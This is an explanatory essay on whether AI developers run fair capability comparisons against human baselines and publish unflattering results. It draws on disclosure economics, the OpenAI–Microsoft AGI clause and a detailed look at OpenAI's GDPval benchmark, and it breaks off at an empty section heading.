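# Whether AI developers will run valid capability tests against humans and publish the results

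## What a valid comparison between an AI system and people requires

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often describe what a system can do by comparing it with people. They test the system on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and report that it reached "human level" or beat experts. This claim depends on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites average scores of about 70% for specialists and scores of 85 to 88% for leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Policymakers and the public use such comparisons to judge which jobs AI could take over and what risks it brings.

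There are three questions to ask about whether developers will test these claims properly and publish the results even when they are unflattering. Did anyone run the comparison? Was it valid, meaning that the result supports the claim? Did the developer publish it in a form that others can check? A company can run a careful trial and never publish it, or publish every detail of a trial that compared its system with unmotivated volunteers. It can also use selective reporting, which means publishing the favourable runs, versions or tests and leaving out the rest.

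Even researchers who build AI tests usually don't compare the results with people's. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT. The codebook lists 146 articles with a human baseline and 305 without. These add up to 451, six more than the number reviewed, and the main text's figure of 32.4% with a baseline is 146 out of 451. The articles came from leading academic conferences, so the count leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it includes human baselines of any quality.

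### Whose performance, and how hard they tried

A claim that an AI system is at "human level" means little unless it specifies which humans. Romero and colleagues object that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and that the result then depends heavily on the sample. A broad sample of adults can support a claim about most people. Showing that a system can do a job requires comparing it with people who do that job, and showing that it surpasses all humans requires comparing it with the best of them.

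*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, shows what an expert baseline involves. It used human participants, 74.4% of whom held doctorates, and matched each person to tasks in their own specialism so that chemists, for example, didn't lower the baseline by guessing at cell biology. *GAIN* (2026), which tests when models follow a rule and when they depart from it, recruited crowdworkers aged 23 or over with work experience and collected seven decisions on each of 1,200 scenarios. This group is a sensible baseline for ordinary judgement but would be useless for chemistry.

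The people being tested also have to try. Testers call the effort to draw out a system's best performance elicitation, and too little of it under-elicitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, applies the same idea to people. Its example paragraph describes an invented study in which 15 specialists get eight hours and $200 an hour, with bonuses of $50 to $200 for higher scores. Afterwards, 14 of them rate their own effort at eight out of ten or better. *GAIN* used a cheaper method, including dummy scenarios that told workers which answer to pick, to catch anyone who was not reading.

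If the people tested make only a half-hearted effort, the human baseline will be too low. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this can overstate the danger in a safety test. In a product announcement, the same flaw makes the product look better, so the developer has much less reason to look for it.

### Time, tools and attempts

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on judgement in experimental research, under nearly matched conditions. The researchers paid each of 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts then had the same computing budget, clock time and coding model (Claude Opus 4.8) as the AI. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, because that was the ability under test.

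Giving people and the model equal time is one defensible rule, but there are others. A model may finish in a minute what takes a specialist an afternoon, and a tight limit then measures speed as much as skill. METR, an independent evaluator, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Readers need to know what time limit a comparison used.

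Tools raise a harder problem, because almost every AI system now runs inside a harness, the software around a model (tools, memory, retries, context management) that lets it carry out a task. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system, including the harness, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not separate cleanly. They acknowledge that a better harness then makes the model look more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also note that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web. They argue that the people in the baseline should at least have the same tools.

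"The same conditions" cannot mean identical in every detail, though. In *GAIN*, people read the same instructions as the models but clicked a button where the models had to produce structured text. That difference seems fair to me, because we would learn nothing about people's judgement by making them type code.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine governments and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice*, recommends that evaluators comparing models always grade the outputs by the same criteria. The prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to see the best each model can do. The same approach works for comparing AI systems with people.

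The number of attempts alone can change whether a system appears to match people. A system that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, but picking out the good try takes an answer key or a grader that ordinary users do not have. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect with invented scores for a model and for experts. The model averages 47.3% over five standard runs and 52.6% with a better harness. With longer limits as well, and only the best of five answers counted, it reaches 63.7%. The experts average 62%. Counting the best of five is fair in a safety test, where one dangerous answer matters, but a claim that a system matches people requires giving the people five tries too.

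### Unseen tasks and blind grading

Contamination occurs when test items or answers reach a model through its training data or through browsing, so that its score overstates its ability. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), this usually happens when public test sets get into training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model memorises them. Bean and colleagues note that models did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, than on GSM8K itself. A person who had seen the answers would be disqualified. For models, the remedy is a held-out test, which the tester keeps private.

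Fresh questions can still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it does not predict how a model handles awkward numbers. Exams designed for people depend on many such assumptions about the test-taker.

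When a task has no answer key, someone has to judge the answers, and a grader who knows which one came from the AI may let expectations affect the score. Blind grading removes the labels, though a distinctive writing style can still reveal the source. Using another model as the grader may also bias the scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably. Results are often reported as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work to a person's, as in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Developers need to report ties separately, because with 45 wins, 15 ties and 40 losses, a developer could truthfully announce that its system won 45% of the time or that it "won or tied" 60% of the time.

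### Google DeepMind's protocol

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed framework for comparing AI with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and propose three steps for the comparison.

The tester first gives the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, varied in difficulty and format, and aimed at specific abilities. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. (An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that designs, runs or checks tests, though its funding and access may still depend on the developer.)

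Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and external tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma in the United States), because real-world work draws on knowledge that people mostly acquire through schooling and develop fully as adults.

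In the last step, the tester calculates the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty and estimates the uncertainty. A system above the median on all ten faculties outperforms at least half the sample on each one, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten outperforms almost everyone.

This sample cannot support a claim about experts. Suppose one adult in 200 practices a certain profession. A representative sample of 1,000 would include about five of them, too few for a separate baseline. On that profession's tasks, a system could outscore 99% of the sample and still score below all five. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a 99th-percentile result. They also say that tests of cognition do not replace tests on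 the actual work a system will do.

Romero and colleagues propose measuring against the whole world population. They define a task's difficulty as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of all people who would solve it and B is a base they estimate for each ability. With B = 10, a task that one person in a thousand can solve is at level 3. This scale has the advantage of meaning the same thing across tests, but nobody has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to estimate p from the results of narrower groups.

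DeepMind's March paper shows profiles of three hypothetical systems and none of a real one, so it gives no evidence that DeepMind has run its own protocol. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to design tests for five of the abilities. Nothing in the protocol's three steps requires a developer to publish a poor profile.

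### A lead of four tasks

Suppose an AI system solves 28 of 40 tasks and people solve 24 of 40. The headline is 70% against 60%. Treat the two results as independent samples, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 40 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 40) ≈ 0.106.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 21 points, so the 95% interval for the 10-point lead runs from about −11 to +31 points. The system could be clearly better than people or somewhat worse. With the same percentages, each side would need about 173 tasks before the interval excluded zero.

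If both sides faced the same 40 tasks, a paired analysis is better because it uses only the tasks where their results differed. The most favourable case for the AI is that it solved every task the people solved and four more. Even then, if the two sides were equally able, all four tasks would favour the same side by chance one time in eight.

Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark articles they reviewed. Testing people is expensive, which keeps samples small, and it is reasonable to give people only a subset of the test items if this is done properly. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests the ability to spot gaps in research plans, drew 100 items at random for the human experts and compared the models on those same items.

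Whether an AI system outperforms people also depends on which human score it is compared with. Suppose the 24 was the median of eleven people, who solved 15, 18, 20, 22, 23, 24, 26, 27, 29, 31 and 35 tasks. The AI's 28 beats the median and eight of the eleven people, but is seven below the best. If the top four are the ones who work in the field, their median is 30, and the AI scores below it. *TasteVal* uses a stricter standard, the best human attempt on each task. Here, the human score would be the number of tasks that at least one of the eleven solved, which is at least 35.

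### What has to be in the report

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, turns much of this into a checklist for system cards (also called model cards or model reports), the documents in which developers report a model's tests and risks at release. It grades the reporting, not the quality of the test. It covers chemistry and biology, but its human-baseline items would suit almost any field.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
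|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias in recruitment |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the AI's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the testers motivated them, time spent on a typical question, and any problems |
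| No baseline: the reason | A brief justification | Supporting detail, such as a rough cost |
| No baseline: the substitute | Another way to interpret the score | Why that comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The baseline details must appear in the developer's own report even when somebody else did the testing. The last two rows matter as much as the others because, under them, a developer that leaves out a baseline has to defend that decision.

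Developers can publish a comparison in varying detail. A headline number, such as "70% against 60%", only lets a reader repeat the claim. A description of the method, along the lines of the table, lets the reader judge whether the comparison was fair. Task-level data, with a row for each task and each participant, let an outsider recompute the interval, run the paired analysis or look at the specialists alone. To replicate the comparison, an outsider also needs the tasks, the exact instructions, the scoring rules, the harness and access to the same version of the model.

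Full replication requires the developer to publish the test tasks, but published tasks can no longer serve as a held-out test. Some biological and chemical material is also too dangerous to release. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show sensitive details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the third party instead of checking the details themselves.

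None of these degrees of openness reveals a test that the developer ran and never mentioned. Pre-registration helps because the developer publicly commits to a design and analysis plan before anyone knows the results, so readers can notice if the results never appear. In the *Evaluation Cards* (2026) checklist, the analysis plan comes before the test begins. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would have falsified their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

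## Why a developer would publish or withhold a result

Without pre-registration, a reader who finds no result can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the outcome. Economists study this problem as voluntary disclosure, in which a seller knows something about a product, can prove it, and chooses whether to do so. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A sensible buyer takes into account that the salesman chose which chart to bring.

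### If buyers read silence as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that sellers can't gain by hiding bad news. Economists call it unravelling.

Suppose many firms each know the quality of their own product, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A firm can prove its quality at no cost, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If no firm disclosed, buyers would pay 50, the average. Every firm above 50 would then do better by disclosing. Once those firms have disclosed, the silent ones lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so firms above 25 disclose too. The price buyers will pay a silent firm falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and keeps falling until only a firm at zero has nothing to gain from disclosing.

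*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, proves that the process can't stop earlier. Suppose firms with quality below some threshold T stay silent. Buyers then value a silent firm at the average quality below T, which here is T/2. But a firm just below T would be valued at almost T if it disclosed, so it would not stay silent.

If AI developers behaved this way, nobody would need to make them publish. A hospital that saw no comparison with radiologists would conclude that the system had done badly, so any developer with a better result would quickly publish it.

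### Costs and missing evidence

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Suppose the cost is 10 and all firms below quality T stay silent. A firm at T then gets T − 10 if it discloses and T/2 if it stays silent. The two are equal when T is 20, so firms below 20 stay silent, and buyers correctly value silence at 10. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) includes in the cost the harm that regulators, consumers or competitors might do to the firm once they have the information.

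Ronald Dye's model of 1985 has no disclosure cost. Instead, some firms have no evidence about their own quality and no way to prove that they have none. Suppose this is true of half of them. Out of 200 firms, 100 have no evidence, and their average quality is 50. Of the 100 that do have evidence, those below T stay silent, which makes T firms with an average of T/2. The firm exactly at T gets the same price either way, so T must equal the average quality of all the silent firms:

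T = (100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T).

This simplifies to T² + 200T = 10,000, so T = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Roughly 41 of the 100 informed firms therefore hide poor results, and buyers can't distinguish them from the 100 firms that have no results. Buyers value the silent firms correctly on average, but they overpay for those hiding poor results and underpay for those without results.

The same equations give the outcome for other values:

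| Assumptions | Informed firms stay silent below | Buyers value silence at |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, every firm has evidence | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Disclosure costs 30 | 60 | 30 |
| One firm in ten has no evidence | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Half of firms have no evidence | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Half have no evidence, and disclosure costs 10 | 51.8 | 41.8 |

In Dye's model, firms hide only below-average results. A large enough disclosure cost makes firms also hide above-average ones, and at a cost of 50 or more, no firm discloses any result on this scale.

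Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two models by giving each firm its own disclosure cost, which buyers can't see. A firm without evidence is treated as having an infinite cost. Silence becomes harder to interpret, because a firm with a high cost may withhold a good result even when a firm with a low cost publishes a mediocre one. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which the older models can't explain.

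Smith suggests that managers might volunteer bad news because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear that shareholders will sue them for withholding it. Earnings appear in the next set of accounts anyway, so a manager who hides a bad quarter gains only a little time. An AI developer may never have to reveal a comparison with humans that went badly, so it is less likely to volunteer the result.

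### How well the assumptions fit AI

Unravelling depends on buyers being able to trust what a firm discloses. In Smith's models, an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit keeps the disclosed figure truthful. AI test scores have only some of this protection. An outsider can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but can't repeat the human side of a comparison without recruiting new participants. The score also depends on the harness and on whether the developer reported the best of many runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI revised several scores for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, within about a day of publishing them. Liability for false claims may deter a company from inventing a score, but a true score from a test set-up that favours the model is harder to challenge.

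Buyers can respond to a missing result only if they notice it. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, an article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, reports that when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, neither the announcement nor the system card included a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test covering 44 occupations. Someone choosing a subscription is unlikely to check a system card for missing tests.

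Even an attentive buyer may not reward a better result. Earlier work showed that sellers can keep some information back when buyers choose among a few discrete options, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) works out how much they can hide. As a simple illustration, suppose an office manager will subscribe to any system with an expected quality of at least 40. If every developer stays silent, the expected quality is 50 and she subscribes. A developer whose system has a quality of 90 gains nothing by proving it, because she would subscribe anyway. A developer whose system has a quality of 10 keeps a customer it would lose if she knew.

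The assumption that buyers know the evidence exists fits AI worst. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, so outsiders knew that it could have tested Astra this way, but not whether it had. OpenAI might have disliked the score, thought the test was out of date, or not run it at all. Tech Trenches therefore treats the omission as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a poor result. Outsiders know even less about most other comparisons with people. About two-thirds of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed had no human baseline, so a missing one hardly stands out.

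A developer may also hold many results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that in earlier models, unravelling fails when buyers are unsure how much evidence a seller has and the seller can't prove that it has no more. Similarly, when a company publishes three favourable comparisons, readers may not know whether it ran only those three or thirty.

Smith shows that in Dye's model, developers with stronger reputations are no more or less likely to publish a result, if quality has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Buyers expect more from a firm they know to be strong, so the better its reputation, the better a result must be for it to publish.

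### Bad tests and tests nobody ran

In all of these models, the firm's quality is a given number, and a firm that discloses it reports it accurately. The models therefore explain why a developer would withhold a result much better than they explain why it would run a badly designed test. Suppose a system's true quality is 30, but the developer compares it with tired volunteers and gets a score of 70. Publishing that score would count as full disclosure in these models.

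The argument could also apply to test design. If buyers treated a missing description of the method as a bad sign, developers with fair tests would have a reason to publish their methods. But spotting a weak human baseline takes far more expertise than noticing a missing score, and a developer that uses a weak baseline still gets an impressive number to advertise.

The models also treat the set of firms with evidence as fixed, but a developer can choose whether to test. In the example where half of firms have no evidence, an untested firm gets the silence price of 41.4. If it could test in secret, it would publish any result above 41.4 and withhold the rest, which would raise its average price to 58.6. The secret test is therefore worth about 17 points to the firm. If buyers can instead see whether the firm has tested, and it must publish whatever it finds, its average price is 50 with or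 without the test, so it would lose money by paying for one. A rule that requires companies to publish completed tests, but doesn't require them to test, could leave the public with fewer tests.

### Reasons to show high capability

Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, writes that topping the leaderboards can help AI companies win customers and sometimes helps them hire engineers and researchers. A claim to outperform professionals could be worth even more to a developer than a lead over a rival model, because employers could use it to compare the system with their own staff.

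Investors are another audience. Forlini connects OpenAI's interest in being seen as making the best models with a possible public share offering in 2027. Such an offering can bring more openness about some things. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner and a large shareholder, recorded $24.1 billion in sales from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, a figure it had never before clearly released in full. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's AI Sales Mostly Come From OpenAI, Disclosures Show* quotes an accounting researcher, Olga Usvyatsky, who thought the disclosure might be tied to OpenAI's plans for an offering. But accountants have standard rules for counting revenue, and there is no equivalent for a claim that a model works better than a lawyer.

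Developers therefore have good reason to run comparisons they expect to win, but no reason to publish a loss unless buyers would assume something worse if they published nothing.

### Reasons to show low capability or say nothing

A high score can cost a developer money if it triggers safeguards. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people) becomes. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want companies to have safeguards in place before each step up. Under an agreement like this, evidence that a system had reached the next step could delay its release. A developer would then have a reason to run safety tests that don't bring out the system's full abilities (under-elicitation). Large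 sums can be at stake. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Disclosure theory has a version of this problem. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm makes another party more likely to take an action that harms the firm. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results.

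Suppose, on the scale from 0 to 100, that publishing any score above 80 brings safeguards costing 60. Disclosure is otherwise free, and every firm has evidence. Firms between about 43 and 80 then disclose, while those below 43 and above 80 stay silent, and buyers value a silent firm at about 43. Even a firm at 100 stays silent, because it would net only 40 by publishing. A regulator can't tell whether a silent firm's system is weak or dangerously strong. This result requires that safeguards depend on what the firm publishes. If they depend on what it finds in private, hiding the score doesn't avoid their cost, and the firm's best way to avoid it is to test less thoroughly.

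Comparisons with humans are also awkward to publish because customers aren't the only people interested in them. If a developer shows that its system does a paralegal's work better and more cheaply, law firms may buy it, but paralegals and legislators may demand restrictions. Instead of publishing the result, the developer can show it to law firms privately and tell everyone else that the product assists paralegals.

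Competition gives developers a reason to publish a headline result and withhold the details that would let others check it. Smith distinguishes between news that discourages competitors and news that attracts them. Proof of a technical advance may persuade competitors to produce less, so the firm is happy to announce it. Evidence of strong demand for a product that everyone can make invites competition, so the firm has a reason to keep it quiet. With a headline such as "70% against 60%", a developer can announce an advance without explaining it. From the task-level results and the harness, rivals could learn which work the system does well and how to catch up.

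Testing people costs money too, although the largest developers can easily afford it. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard describes a hypothetical study of 15 specialists that would cost $24,000 in fees and at most $3,000 in bonuses. Repeating it for all 44 occupations in GDPval would cost about $1.2 million, or 0.005% of the sales Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in a year. Longer tasks and expert graders would add to the cost, and recruiting specialists takes time that a company may not have just before a launch. The cost alone could prevent a university group or a small company from running a good baseline.

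### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, has almost the same definition, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* points out that this arrangement gave OpenAI an obvious reason to announce AGI as early as possible and Microsoft an equally obvious reason to slow the announcement down.

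The definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. Under a 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information reported the following year, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). That is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't compare AI with people. A system could earn the money while doing most jobs worse than a person, or earn less despite outperforming people at most jobs.

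In October 2025 the companies brought in outside judges. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. A good deal depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
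- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 in any case, and would include models built after AGI.

Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were also to last until AGI. Microsoft did not say in the announcement who would sit on the panel, what evidence it would see or whether it would publish its reasons. The process began only when OpenAI made a declaration, so the panel could stop OpenAI from claiming too much but had no role if OpenAI withheld a strong result. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

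OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the deal two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells.

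These are the most recent terms the companies have announced. OpenAI did not mention the expert panel or the rights to research methods in its April statement. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Brockman said at the Astra launch in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to an Axios report that Tech Trenches quotes.

At the same briefing, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had arrived. The new terms had removed a procedure under which OpenAI would have needed an outside panel to confirm such a claim before the company could benefit from it. His remark doesn't show that the old contract had kept him quiet, because an informal comment to reporters might never have counted as a declaration.

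### Whether competition would produce openness

An optimist would say that one company is enough to get others to publish. Suppose a large developer gives its next model to an outside tester before release and promises to publish the result whatever it is. It could then present itself as the developer that lets others check its claims. Customers could ask its rivals to do the same, and a rival that refused would stand out.

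A standard test that any developer can take supports the weakest assumption in the unravelling argument, because buyers stop believing that a silent developer has no evidence. In Dye's model, if the share of firms without evidence falls from half to one in ten, the threshold below which firms stay silent drops from 41 to 24, and it reaches zero once every firm has evidence. Large companies and governments could speed this up by refusing to sign contracts for untested models.

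Something similar happened with cars. Euro NCAP, a European programme of independent crash tests, began publishing safety ratings in 1997. Carmakers attacked the programme at first and said no car could achieve the top rating. Volvo achieved it about five months later. The tests are voluntary, and manufacturers take part because good ratings help sell cars.

The reply is that developers are better off if none of them discloses. Smith notes that when disclosure is costly, firms would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. In the example with a disclosure cost of 10, four in five firms disclose, so the average cost is 8 points per firm. The average price is 50 whether or not anyone discloses, so if all the firms stayed silent, they would save an average of 8 points each.

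This works only if no firm defects, and in the simple model one would, because a firm at 90 could disclose and net 80 instead of 50. AI developers have less reason to defect because they already publish scores from tests they chose and ran themselves, which lets several of them claim to lead at the same time. If four evenly matched developers took a single common test, each would have a one in four chance of coming first. If each reported its own results instead, all four could probably find something to come first in.

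Ambiguity hurts whichever company is really ahead. Forlini suggests that confusion over changing scores could make it hard for customers and investors to tell which models are best, and could weaken OpenAI's case that its own models are the best ahead of a share offering. A developer confident of winning a common test should therefore want one. But it must commit before it sees the result, and if it is already known as the leader, a tie would damage that reputation.

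A developer can also agree to outside tests of coding, where it expects to do well, and decline outside tests of medical advice. Customers may not mind, especially if they only want a coding tool. An AI developer might well worry, as carmakers never had to, that a test will show its product performs too well. An outside tester could find the system good enough at hacking to require new safeguards, or good enough at accountancy to alarm accountants. Competition for customers does little to make a company publish those results.

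## Tests against professionals in office work and engineering

OpenAI volunteered one large comparison between AI systems and professionals, named GDPval after gross domestic product (GDP). *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the test and graded the work.

### How GDPval works

The team began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector it chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. It used one of OpenAI's own models to classify work as digital or not. The 44 chosen occupations span fields such as law, nursing, software development and journalism, and together pay about $3 trillion a year.

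Professionals then turned their own work into tasks. They needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work the professional produced. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the example of a mechanical engineer who has to design a test bench for a cable-winding system and hand over a 3D model and a slide presentation. The professionals reported that a task takes seven hours on average. At least three reviewers checked each of the 1,320 tasks, and the professionals revised the tasks in response.

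OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and based its results on them. A grader from the same occupation sees the request and the reference files, then ranks the deliverables without knowing who made them. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a working year of experts' time.

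### A rival's model came first

Four of the seven models tested were OpenAI's, but the best was Claude Opus 4.1, made by a rival, Anthropic. Graders rated Claude's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. If the 220 tasks are a random sample, the margin of error is at most about 6.6 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 41% to 54%.

OpenAI tried to let Claude do well by running it through Anthropic's own interface, where it could use a new feature for creating files. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points, and OpenAI reported this gain as a separate experiment.

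They also reported how bad GPT-5's failures were. Other experts rated its work in a sample of the comparisons it had lost, and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The 3% that were catastrophic included mistakes such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. A win rate doesn't show this, because it counts a dangerous answer the same as a narrow loss.

OpenAI has published an unflattering result at least once, but losing to Claude probably did it little harm. The same study showed OpenAI's models improving steadily and GPT-5 doing especially well on accuracy, and a finding that AI nearly matches professionals helps every company that sells AI. In Dye's model, a firm publishes a result if it is better than what buyers would assume if the firm published nothing, and second place could easily have met that condition. OpenAI also made no commitment to keep publishing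 GDPval scores, and it left them out of the Astra launch a year later.

The less flattering numbers are also harder to find. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the models worked about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts, counting only the models' running time and fees. An appendix to the study works out the time needed if an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task when the work isn't good enough:

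T = M + R + (1 − w) × H.

For GPT-5, the model's working time M is about 4.5 minutes, the expert's review time R is 109 minutes, the model's win rate w is 0.39, and the time H an expert needs to do the task alone is 404 minutes. T is therefore about 360 minutes, 11% less than the expert would need alone. With GPT-4o, an older model, the expert would have finished sooner by working alone. These figures are rough, because the study elsewhere gives the average time for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours (about 569 minutes) rather than 404 minutes.

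### What it means to win

Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognises AI work might mark it down out of dislike or be impressed by it. The results don't show which happened more often.

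If ties count as wins, two equal competitors each score 50% plus half the share of ties. For example, if two equally good professionals tie in 15% of comparisons, each wins 42.5% and scores 57.5%. A model that scores 50% is therefore still behind the professionals, and Claude's 47.6% is further behind than it looks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports wins alone as well as wins plus ties.

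The model is also compared with only one professional's attempt at each task. If that attempt was poor, the model can win with worse work than most people in the occupation would have produced. But the professional also wrote the task and knew exactly what was wanted, an advantage a colleague wouldn't have. Work from several professionals on the same task would show how often one competent person beats another, which would be a better standard for the model.

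Graders disagreed fairly often. Patwardhan and colleagues score a pair of graders 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they prefer opposite sides and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie, and the average score was 70.8%. Random grading errors make a model that is behind look closer to the professionals, and they would shrink the lead of a model that is ahead. Suppose a model's work is better on 30 tasks out of 100, and graders pick the wrong side one time in five. The model wins 24 of those 30 comparisons and 14 of the other 70, so it scores 38%. Two such graders would agree 68% of the time, which is close to GDPval's figure.

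Results also varied widely by file format. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 45% on Excel files but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 won 36% on Excel files and 22% on plain text. The Decoder suggests that neat layout and good visuals sway graders, and that models lose this advantage in plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the gap might come from the type of work rather than the format. But the prompt that gained GPT-5 five points was mostly about formatting, which suggests that appearance matters to graders. Good formatting is part of professional work, but a win on appearance isn't evidence of better legal or financial judgement.

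GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. The model gets all the necessary information in the prompt and has one attempt, without feedback. The tasks don't require conversations with colleagues, proprietary software, personal data or extensive knowledge that people learn on the job and rarely write down. To see how much the detailed instructions helped, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out the context.

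Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. GDPval is reasonable evidence about self-contained tasks that someone has already defined, but much weaker evidence about whole jobs. Win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer.

### What outsiders can repeat

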